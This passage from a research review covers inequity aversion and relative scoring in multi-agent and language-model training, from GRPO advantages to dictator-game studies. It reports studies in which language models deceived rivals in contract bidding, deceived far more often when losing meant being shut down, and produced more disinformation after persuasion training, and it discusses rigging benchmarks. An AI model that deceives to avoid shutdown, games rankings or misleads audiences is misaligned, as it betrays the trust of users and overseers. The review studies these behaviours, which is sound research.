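Mohamed and colleagues let each agent estimate other agents' rewards from its own experience. An agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the same predictor to another agent's observations and actions, in effect estimating what it would have earned in the other's place. The estimates go into a running score and then into the usual envy and guilt penalties. One version also adds an estimate of what the other agent is about to earn, so that a cleaner gets credit for apples that haven't grown yet.

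In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with this look-ahead earned 1,353, compared with 964 for agents that saw the true rewards. The poorest agent earned about 252 instead of 96, and each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning. The look-ahead may well explain most of the gain, since the agents with the true rewards didn't have it, so these results don't show that estimated rewards are better than true ones.

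The method also requires a lot of information. During training, each agent needs the observations and actions of all the others, and in the main tests each agent could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted the view to a 15 × 15 window, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. The reward estimates were still accurate, but the look-ahead estimated each agent's prospects from a different part of the map and so produced false gaps between them. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation.

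An agent that judges others by its own rewards will also misjudge agents whose rewards differ. In a further test, two of the five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. They ate about as many apples as the others, so they got about twice the return. Agents that saw the true rewards did no better at correcting this gap.

Demir and colleagues have agents share information. Each agent reads the rescaled scores of the agents it can see and copies those agents' most recent estimates of the scores it can't see. This performed about as well as giving every agent full information, but it requires agents to report their scores honestly. An agent would have a good reason to understate its score if envious agents around it could fine it with their beams.

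## Training methods that score agents against each other

Developers often compare agents' scores to judge performance rather than fairness. A score of 60, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how other agents did on the same task. Rewarding agents based on this comparison encourages sabotage only if an agent can lower its rivals' scores.

### Several attempts at one question

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way to train language models to reason. The model answers the same question several times, say eight. An automatic checker gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

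A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight answers are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six are right, each right answer has an advantage of only about 0.58.

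This looks like a contest, since a right answer earns more when the others fail. But the model writes each answer separately and the checker marks each one separately, so nothing in one answer can lower another's reward. From any one answer's point of view, the average of the others is a fixed number b. Let π(y) be the model's probability of giving answer y, and let ∇ stand for the effect of a small change in the model's parameters. Subtracting b from every reward changes the average update by

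−b·Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = −b·∇Σ π(y) = −b·∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Training therefore still pushes the model towards right answers and nothing else. Subtracting the average only makes the updates less noisy.

Including an answer's own reward in μ makes no real difference, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. In a group of G answers, R_i − μ equals (G − 1)/G times the gap between R_i and the average of the other rewards. With eight answers, every advantage is 7/8 as large as it would be if μ left out the answer's own reward.

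Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by σ gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, because nearly all the answers to them get the same reward, which makes σ small. In a large group, a question that the model answers correctly with probability p has σ = √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by σ multiplies its weight by 2 when p is 0.5 and by about 4.6 when p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick calculate that on a large set of real maths problems, this raises extreme questions' share of the training signal from 13.9 to 24.7 percent.

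The division may have little effect in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two short runs without the division, compared with 0.526 with it. The division affects which questions count most, but it doesn't let one answer harm another.

### When one answer affects another's reward

The argument fails if the rewards depend on each other. Suppose a developer wants varied answers and gives a bonus to any answer that differs from the rest of its group. In a group of two, both answers get the bonus if they differ and neither does if they match. Their rewards are equal either way, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model doesn't learn to vary its answers.

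*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) generalises this example. When rewards depend on the group, GRPO trains each answer to maximise its own reward minus the average of the others. In a group of eight, each of the other seven rewards has a weight of −1/7. These relative rewards always sum to zero, and the paper likens the result to natural selection that favours spite. A variant called Team-GRPO trains on the group's total reward instead, so it does reward answers for being different.

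Which scores are grouped together also matters. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that proposes moves for both sides of a zero-sum game. If training scores the same answer once for each player and puts both scores in one group, they cancel exactly and the model learns nothing about strategy.

### Rivals in a shared environment

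Now suppose n agents share an environment, and a developer scores each by its own result minus the group's average. One agent can take d from each of its peers at a cost of k to itself. Its own result changes by −k and the group's average by −[k + (n − 1)d]/n, so its relative score changes by

−k + [k + (n − 1)d]/n = (n − 1)(d − k)/n

This is positive whenever d exceeds k. In that case, an agent that wants a high score has a reason to harm its peers, even if it doesn't care about rank.

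For example, suppose five agents start with 10 each, with d = 2 and k = 1. If one attacks, it has 9 and the others have 8. The average is 8.2, so the attacker's relative score rises from 0 to 0.8. If all five attack, each ends up with 1 and every relative score is 0 again. A developer who watched only the relative scores would see nothing wrong, although the group has lost 90 percent of its total. No agent would gain by stopping alone, because its relative score would fall to −0.8.

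Relative scoring encourages more harm than ordinary envy does. Suppose an attack lowers the attacker's reward by k and the reward of each peer it hits by d. An inequity-averse agent with an envy weight of 0.5 that is behind all its peers attacks them only if d is more than 3k, and it has no reason to attack once it is ahead. An agent with a relative score attacks whenever d exceeds k, whether it is ahead or behind. If it can hit only one peer, d must exceed (n − 1)k, or 4k in a group of five.

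Scoring agents against each other discourages them from helping. Suppose an agent can clean a river, which gives each of its four peers a reward of 3 and the agent itself a net reward of 2. The group's average reward rises by 2.8, so the agent's score relative to that average falls by 0.8, and it leaves the river dirty.

Rewarding agents for a mix of their own and relative results weakens both effects. In *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking* (2019), each agent's reward is (1 − w) times its own result minus w times the average of the others. An agent that gives up k of its own result to lower every peer's by d gains if d/k exceeds (1 − w)/w. That threshold is 1 at w = 0.5 but 9 at w = 0.1, so when the relative component is small, sabotage is worthwhile only if each peer loses much more than the saboteur.

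Scoring two agents against each other can hurt both, as a small trading experiment shows. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis* (2019) trained two programs to sell shares in the same market and penalized whichever earned the lower reward. After 1,500 rounds of training, both did well. By 10,000 rounds, one had learned to sell everything on the first day, and both lost more on their sales than programs trained without the penalty.

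### What economists learned from tournaments

In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed these incentives in firms that pay by rank, where the worker with the higher output gets a larger prize. Suppose each worker's output is effort plus luck. An extra unit of effort is then worth the gap between the prizes multiplied by how much that effort raises the chance of winning. A larger gap produces more effort, and the firm needs a larger gap to get the same effort when luck matters more. Lazear and Rosen showed that for workers who don't mind risk, the right gap produces the same effort as paying for each unit of output.

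Bengt Holmström argued in 1982 that comparing workers helps when they share some of their luck. Suppose shared luck has a variance of 4 and each worker's own luck has a variance of 1. Pay based on one worker's output then has a variance of 5, while pay based on the difference between two workers' outputs has a variance of 2. Without shared luck, these variances are 1 and 2, so comparison makes pay riskier without benefiting the firm.

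This is a good explanation of why GRPO compares answers to the same question. The question's difficulty is luck that all the answers share, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Generating the answers separately also avoids sabotage, the main drawback of comparing workers, which Lazear analysed in 1989. A larger prize gap makes workers try harder but also gives them more reason to sabotage colleagues, so a firm whose workers can hurt each other should pay them more equally. Lowering w in the mixed reward above likewise reduces learned agents' incentive to hurt each other.

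These models assume that workers care only about their own pay, but fruit pickers worked more slowly under relative pay, apparently to spare their co-workers.

### Selection without a score

Relative payoffs can also shape behaviour even when nobody rewards an agent for beating its rivals. If a training method copies successful agents and removes unsuccessful ones, a trait spreads when its carriers do better than the other agents, even if everyone ends up worse off. Biologists use "spite" for a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more.

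In 1988 Mark Schaffer showed that selection can favour spite in a finite population. Suppose one member of a population of N gives up k of its own fitness to reduce another's by d. The others lose d/(N − 1) on average, so the spiteful member gains on them if d exceeds (N − 1)k. This means d must be more than 4 times k in a population of five and more than 999 times k in a population of a thousand, so selection almost never favours this sort of spite in a very large population.

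*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz in which a strategy spreads according to the difference between its payoff and its opponent's in each encounter. Because the comparison is local, hurting the opponent helps a strategy spread however large the population is. A training process that repeatedly pits two agents against each other and copies the winner would have the same effect.

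Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran a selection experiment with language models. Each population had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. The agents did hard arithmetic for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, every token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1, and accuracy didn't affect pay. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable survivors.

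Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the first market and fell from 37 to 10 percent in the second. At the start, agents in the second market used about 309 tokens per question, which would bankrupt an average agent in five rounds. Agents with brief instructions survived longer, but their brief working produced wrong answers. Accuracy didn't fall in a third condition, where removal and copying were random, so selection rather than copying seems to explain the drop in the second market.

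The result shows that a population's behaviour can change as though its members were responding to an incentive when no individual agent is. The agents never learned the payment rule and had no memory or feedback, so none of them could have been trying to win. They also couldn't hurt each other, so the result isn't evidence of spite.

### Language models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate, or article, the model wrote two competing messages. Another language model played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message that most of the 20 people preferred. In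 a second method, "text feedback", the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

The trained models did slightly better than their untrained versions. With text feedback, their win rates were 50.5 to 57.5 percent. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. A separate model then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

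| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The best-known figure, a 188.6 percent increase in social media disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama's rate fell in the same task. The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

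El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. Populism rose again, by an average of 19 percent, and so did misrepresentation, by an average of 18 percent. Disinformation in campaigns didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The increases in populism and misrepresentation therefore seem fairly reliable, while the other two effects depend on the audience.

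Competition may not be the cause, however. Both training methods pick the winner of two messages rather than scoring each on its own, so the experiment can't show whether a simple approval rating would have done the same damage. It may well have, because the audience couldn't check the facts and an invented product detail could win approval without a rival. The pitches also had no way to harm each other. The results are better evidence of reward misspecification, because the reward measured approval while the principal also wanted the truth.

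*Evolving Deception* (2026) had language models bid against each other for contracts. Even before any adaptation, and with no mention of deception in their instructions, the models deceived in more than 84 percent of cases. Explicit permission to deceive led to more false claims but did not improve win rates in single-round bidding. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, agents that could rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results became more deceptive and won more contracts. This evidence has a similar gap, because winning the contract rewarded the false claims, but a seller with no competitors might exaggerate too.

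### Leaderboards

Developers of AI models face relative scores themselves. On LM Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a ranking. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers divide costly investment among skills such as coding and maths to raise their win rate. The two sides' chances of winning each comparison add up to 1, so if every developer improves equally, all the win rates stay the same even though everyone has paid for the improvement. This is like the sabotage example, except that here the AI models get better.

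Raman and colleagues followed 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and their data fit a contest of this kind. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next release improved by about 4.8 points more. From July 2024, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent and its advantage over the fiftieth by 66 percent, though developers kept some distinct strengths. Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of this, because cause and effect are hard to separate when competition and model development change together.

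Developers can also raise their rank without building a better model. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's data as a way to manipulate the ranking. Such training raises the developer's score without changing its rivals' raw scores. Vote rigging, which earlier researchers have studied, is closer to sabotage because a false vote for one model also counts against its opponent.

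Rank can be a noisy reward even when nobody cheats. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. Of the 45 pairs, only 5 had a clear winner that didn't depend on how the tasks were weighted. In 39 pairs, the difference was too small or too uncertain to call. A prize for moving up one place on this leaderboard would mostly reward luck, and by Lazear and Rosen's argument it would do little to encourage improvement.

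### Removing the relative reward

An observer can test whether an agent has learned to care about relative standing, or is only responding correctly to a relative score, by removing the relative reward and seeing whether the harm continues. For the agent that could give up 1 to reduce each of four peers' results by 2, the attack raises its relative score by 0.8. If only its own result counts, the attack lowers its reward by 1. An agent that merely wants a high score should then stop attacking, while one that values being ahead may continue.

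The test is hard to run well. If developers stop training a reinforcement learning agent and then change the reward, the agent may be unable to detect the change. It keeps attacking out of habit, which reveals little about what it would do elsewhere. If they continue training with the new reward, the attacks will probably fade whatever the agent had learned before, because attacking now lowers its reward. A better test gives the agent a new task with an unfamiliar way to harm others, makes it clear that only its own result counts, and lets it see how its peers are doing. Language models suit this design because the instructions can state the new rule.

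Harming others is evidence of a wish to be ahead only if the harm brings the agent no other benefit. In *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), agents earned 5 for eating food, lost 1 for dying and lost 0.1 for each attack, and they were not scored relative to each other. With about 225 agents, they gathered food peacefully. With 630, those far from the food began attacking others. Fewer rivals could mean more food, so ordinary self-interest can explain the attacks, but an observer who saw only the agents' behaviour might easily mistake it for a wish to be ahead.

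Testing whether a relative reward taught an agent to harm its peers also requires a comparison with the same model trained only on its own results. Language models may already have picked up envy from human writing, which some tests try to measure, so an agent that still harms its peers after the relative reward is removed didn't necessarily learn to do so from that reward. The test should include choices where the agent is already ahead. Giving up some of its own reward to hurt a peer who is behind suggests that the agent cares about relative standing, since an inequity-averse agent would gain nothing from it.

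*Lying to Win* (2026) uses a similar design to study deception, but the incentive is a threat instead of a relative score. Three language models played the same game under different instructions. Without any threat, none of them deceived. When the instructions only defined what counted as losing, Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived in 1.28 percent of cases and Qwen-3-235B in 0.32 percent. When losing meant being shut down, the rates rose to 26.72 percent for Gemini and 42 percent for Qwen, while GPT-4o's stayed at zero. The deception therefore looks like a response to the incentive rather than a general tendency to lie.

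El and Zou tested their trained models on new products, candidates and articles, but always in the task they had trained for. A removal test would ask the same models for a plain product description, with no audience to win over and no rival message. False claims that persisted in this test would show a lasting habit of exaggeration. To show a concern for relative standing, the models would also have to give up something of their own to stay ahead of a rival.

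## Fairness in language models' choices when dividing money

Developers rarely choose a language model's envy and guilt weights, so researchers have to estimate them from the model's choices, mostly in the dictator game.

### Ten models as dictators

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models. In one game, the model chooses what share of a pot to offer a recipient. If the recipient refuses, the model keeps the whole pot, so a selfish player offers nothing. In a control called the pie game, the model divides the pot and the recipient picks which portion to take. Even a selfish player should then make the portions equal, because the recipient will take the larger one.

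The dictator game prompt had three versions, in which the model advised someone called Player A, played in the first person, or took the role of Player A in a scenario told in the third person. The table shows the estimated average offer in each version, as a percentage of the pot, when the prompt didn't ask for a reason.

| Model | Adviser | First person | As Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
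| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7 | 29.2 | 51.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8 | 15.9 | 43.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the pie game, all eight models with reported results offered close to half. Gemma 3 can evidently tell this game from the control, where it offered nothing. OLMo 2 offered about half in both games and might halve any pot, so the control is less informative about it.

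The size of the pot made almost no difference to the offers, but the wording often did. A model's low offers as an adviser needn't conflict with its high offers as a player, because an adviser has no payoff of its own. The results from the other two versions are harder to reconcile. Both give the model the same role and payoffs, yet Mistral Small 3.1 offered 16 percent in one and 44 percent in the other.

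A tendency to please the user doesn't explain the pattern well either. The user is the recipient in the first-person prompt that Cook and colleagues print, so a model with that tendency should be most generous there. But only Maverick and Phi 4 clearly offered more in that version than as Player A, and four models clearly offered less.

The reasons some models gave suggest that they were thinking of a different game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 explained a minimal offer with "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both arguments make sense in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game a refusal would make the model richer.

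### From offers to weights

Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers. They swap the usual letters, so their α is the penalty for being ahead and their β the penalty for being behind, and they report logarithms. In the usual notation, with guilt weight β and envy weight α, offering a share p of a pot of 1 is worth

v(p) = (1 − p) − β·max(1 − 2p, 0) − α·max(2p − 1, 0)

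Because a model that always chose the best p would never vary its offer, the method adds random noise of size λ to the value of each option. The probability of offering p, which varies in steps of a tenth, is then proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), so higher-value offers are more likely but lower-value ones still occur. The table gives the fitted values after undoing the swap and the logarithms.

| Model | Guilt weight β | Envy weight α | Noise λ |
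|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |

Cook and colleagues conclude that every fitted model except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are. Their human benchmark, converted from logarithms, is 0.42 for α, which measures guilt, and 0.49 for β. They attribute both values to Nunnari and Pozzi, but the average guilt weight in that meta-analysis is 0.331, or 0.290 in an earlier version. The 0.42 looks like the earlier version's average for envy, and the 0.49 matches none of the averages. Using the correct average for guilt would lower the benchmark,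 so this mistake doesn't weaken the claim that the models have more guilt than people.

### Why the size of the weights is uncertain

The more serious problem is that dictator offers provide very little information about the size of the guilt weight, β. Without noise, any β above 1/2 predicts an even split, so a model with β = 0.6 and one with β = 3.7 would make identical offers. The fitted size of β therefore depends entirely on the offers that differ from an even split.

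Even those offers can't settle it. Below one half, raising the offer by a tenth changes its value by 0.1(2β − 1). Above one half, another tenth changes it by −0.1(1 + 2α). The noise divides both, so the predicted offers depend only on two quantities:

(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

The model has three unknowns, α (envy), β and λ (noise), and many combinations of them give exactly the same predictions. For example, Phi 4's fitted values make an offer of 50 percent about 1.9 times as likely as an offer of 40 percent. Halving λ to 0.16 while lowering β to 0.99 and α to 0.66 leaves every such ratio unchanged, as does setting λ to 0.07, β to 0.71 and α to 0. If Cook and colleagues fitted the model as they wrote it, the parameter values they report must come partly from something other than the offers, such as where the search for the best fit started.

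Apart from Maverick, all the fitted models have a β above 1/2, well above the human average of about a third. That puts them with the large minority of people who share equally as dictators, but it doesn't show that they dislike being ahead more than those people do.

Taken literally, the fitted values also make the odd prediction that eight of the nine models would burn their own money to reduce their lead, because their guilt weight, β, is above 1. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), like Fehr and Schmidt, defines β to be below 1. Cook and colleagues didn't give the models a chance to burn money, though this would be an easy way to test the estimates. If envy is zero, a β between 0.70 and 0.90 fits the offers of seven of the eight models equally well, and predicts that they would share money but not burn it. The exception is OLMo 2, whose fitted values make offers above half more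 common than offers below half.

The evidence for the envy estimates is weaker still. A dictator falls behind only by giving away more than half, which a selfish player also avoids. Maverick has the highest envy weight in the table, even though it usually offered almost nothing and so rarely came near the point where envy could matter.

Gemma 3 is missing from the table because it always offered zero. Any guilt weight (β) below 1/2 predicts an offer of zero, and the fit keeps improving as the noise shrinks, so no finite parameter values fit best. Cook and colleagues infer that Gemma's β is very low, but the human average of 0.331 would also predict an offer of zero every time.

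### Games that reveal envy

Envy is easier to measure when another player can get ahead. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o three games that van Leeuwen and Alger had earlier given to 112 people. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses to cooperate or defect, then the other does, and the second player always earns more by defecting. In the trust game, the first player can invest, and the second can return some of the proceeds or keep them all. The ultimatum game offers a choice between an equal and an unequal split.

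GPT-4o was more cooperative than people. As the second player in the prisoner's dilemma, it returned cooperation 98 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. It proposed the equal split in 96 percent of ultimatum games, compared with 51 percent for people. In a fit to all three games, its guilt weight was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, and its envy weight was 0.04, compared with 0.16. So GPT-4o seems more averse than people to being ahead and less averse to being behind.

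Lu and colleagues use these weights only to summarise behaviour, not to describe what happens inside the model. People cooperated more when cooperation paid better, whereas GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. A fixed habit of cooperating would produce much the same weights.

Corazzini and colleagues also found more guilt (β = 0.54) than envy (α = 0.45) in Gemma-7B. The envy estimate is probably too high. The smallest positive offer in their ultimatum game was one unit, and the model accepted nearly every offer of that size, as a player with no envy would, so these data can only set an upper limit on its envy.

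### Bargaining over different stakes

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play both roles in the ultimatum game, with pots from $10 to $10,000. The prompts varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the opponent was a person or another AI. As responders, the models stated the lowest share they would accept. If a player refuses anything below a share s, the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives it an envy weight of s/(1 − 2s), shown in the last column of the table.

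| Model | Average offer (%) | Lowest acceptable share (%) | Implied envy weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | 0.12 |
| Mistral, 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | 7.10 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | 1.32 |

The average human weights predict a threshold of about 24 percent for a typical person. Four of the six models had lower thresholds, and the two smallest had higher ones. The implied weights are rough because they come from average thresholds and from hypothetical answers about what the models would refuse.

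Context had large effects that the averages don't show. When the DeepSeek model played for itself against another AI, it offered about 54 percent of $10 but only 6 percent of $10,000. Against a person, it offered half at every stake. With larger pots, four of the six models offered a smaller share on average, GPT-5 mini offered the same share, and Gemma offered a larger one. Four models offered people more than they offered other AIs, but Gemma offered people less. Llama 3.3 gave away almost everything when it played for itself against another AI, but it advised a person facing an AI to offer only about 7 percent of $10 and almost none of $10,000.

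The Fehr–Schmidt formula contains nothing that could produce such switches, unless an AI opponent and a human one count differently as members of the reference group. It also can't explain offers above one half. For such an offer s, the proposer gets

U = (1 − s) − α(2s − 1)

and this rises with s only if α is below −1/2, which means that the proposer strongly values the other player's lead. Fear of refusal is no explanation either, because an inequity-averse responder always accepts half.

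The models most often explained their offers by saying that the other player might refuse. In one answer, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to the AI opponent so that it would accept. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback has made such models too accommodating. That is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after such training. Poor reasoning may also be a cause, at least in the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

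Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the models lost. They assumed that a person refuses any offer below 25 percent of the pot and that an AI opponent refuses offers below the model's own average threshold. A proposer can therefore earn at most 75 percent from a person. Offering half earns 50 percent, a third less than the maximum, while offering 20 percent earns nothing because the person refuses.

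All the models forgo money by this measure, and most forgo more when the opponent is a person. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the losses against people may come from overcorrecting for politeness, but low offers can cause them too. When GPT-5 mini plays for itself, it forgoes about 8 percent against an AI and 60 percent against a person. It typically offers a person only about 18 percent, so most of the loss comes from offers the person would presumably refuse. The DeepSeek model forgoes everything when it advises a person facing an AI, because it recommends offers of around 10 percent, which is less than it would itself accept.

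Comparing the ultimatum and dictator games is a cleaner test of whether models account for the threat of refusal. An inequity-averse proposer should offer at least as much when the other player can refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games on ten models, with pots from 20 to 200,000 rupees and 150 answers per condition. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, offered more in the ultimatum game, with one exception at the highest stake. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators. No pair of inequity-aversion weights explains this second pattern, so a β fitted to such a model would measure something other than inequity aversion.

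### Punishing unfairness to others

In third-party punishment, an observer can pay to punish someone who treated another person unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving four language models different personas. A dictator divided 30 points with a receiver. The observer had 10 points and could pay 0 to 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero.

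All four models punished more than people did. O3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds, and DeepSeek-R1's were about 45 times. People punished more when the split was more unequal and less when punishment cost more. The models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about level as inequality grew. Cost generally had less effect on the models than on people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more.

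The jump is hard to explain with envy. At 15–15, the dictator and the receiver are each 5 points ahead of the observer. At 16–14, they are 6 and 4 points ahead. The formula averages the two gaps, so the observer's penalty is 5α in both cases. Destroying the dictator's earnings reduces that penalty by only 0.5α more after the unequal split, because the receiver is still ahead by 4 points instead of 5. The models behaved more as if they followed a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment.

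Both people and models also punished more when they first had to rate their emotions on two numerical scales. The increase was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. How much a model pays for fairness therefore depends partly on what else the prompt asks for, whether or not the ratings correspond to anything like an emotion.

A guilt weight estimated from a model's own offers would not predict that the model gives up almost any amount to punish a two-point difference between others. This is a risk for developers whose agents can sanction one another.

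### Hiding the game and steering the model

Cook and colleagues tried to change the models' dictator offers without changing the payoffs. One version recast the game as a currency trade, in which a trader may offer a buyer a discount of p on a position worth $100,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. A selfish trader would still offer no discount, and the models' offers generally moved towards zero, with both Llama 4 models' offers falling all the way to it.

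If the models were simply averse to unequal payoffs, disguising the game should not have changed their choices. They may have given less because an institutional buyer isn't in the trader's reference group, just as people give less to more distant recipients. The disguise may also have stopped the models from recognising a famous experiment and recalling how people behave in it, which their written reasoning at least partly supports. Either way, a company that measured a model's generosity with the standard wording and then used it as a trader could badly overestimate how much it would give away.

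Personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues asked seven models to answer as one of 60 fictional Americans, such as a secretary from Dallas, and collected about 25,000 answers from each. Persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and less than 6 percent in every other model's. Most models kept their preference for near-equal splits and justified it in character. Gemma 3 had always offered zero without a persona but became more generous with one, so its earlier offers aren't evidence of fixed selfishness.

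The third method changes the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Cook and colleagues recorded these lists for pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". The difference between the two lists is called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the layer's numbers while the model processes another prompt pushes its answer towards one of the two descriptions.

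All the prompt pairs used the currency disguise, but the resulting vectors also worked in the ordinary dictator game. Steering towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and steering towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when steered extremely hard. So the models represent the contrast between fairness and self-interest in a similar way in both games, even though they behave differently in them. But the vectors come from instructions to be fair or selfish, so they may change how strongly a model follows such an instruction without changing any weight it gives to unequal payoffs.

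Ma (2025), in *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, used a related method to separate the influences on a dictator's choice. For instance, to find the effect of age, he averaged a model's internal activity over many games in which its character was 20 years old and subtracted that from the average for 40-year-olds. Changing the resulting vector can substantially alter how age affects the offer. A developer could use such a method to stop an irrelevant detail from influencing how a model divides money.

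### Training on a chosen utility function

Developers can also train a model to follow a utility function of their choice. Lu and colleagues first told GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested, but it still cooperated at high rates. They then trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples from the prisoner's dilemma. A program calculated the best choice under a given utility function, and each example showed the calculation step by step.

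One version had a selfish utility function. The other version's function gave half its weight to the payoff the model would get if everyone acted as it did, an idea Lu and colleagues take from Kant. Neither function included envy or guilt.

The model trained to be selfish never cooperated as the second player in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the original nearly always cooperated if the first player did. Training reduced the fitted guilt weight from 0.61 to 0.22, though the target was zero.

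However, the model hadn't learned to maximise its payoff in general. In one game, it predicted that the other player would cooperate about half the time whatever the model did. On that prediction, cooperating first would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50, yet the model cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues think it may have learned to do this because cooperating first was the right answer in many of the training examples.

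In the ultimatum game, which wasn't part of its training, the selfish version always refused 15 points when the proposer would get 85, even though refusing left it with only 10. People accepted this offer 81 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o accepted it 54 percent of the time. A few hundred examples from one game can evidently change a model's choices in that game while leaving it less selfish in another. A developer who wants an agent without social preferences should therefore test it on games that differ from the training examples.

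### Reasoning and generosity

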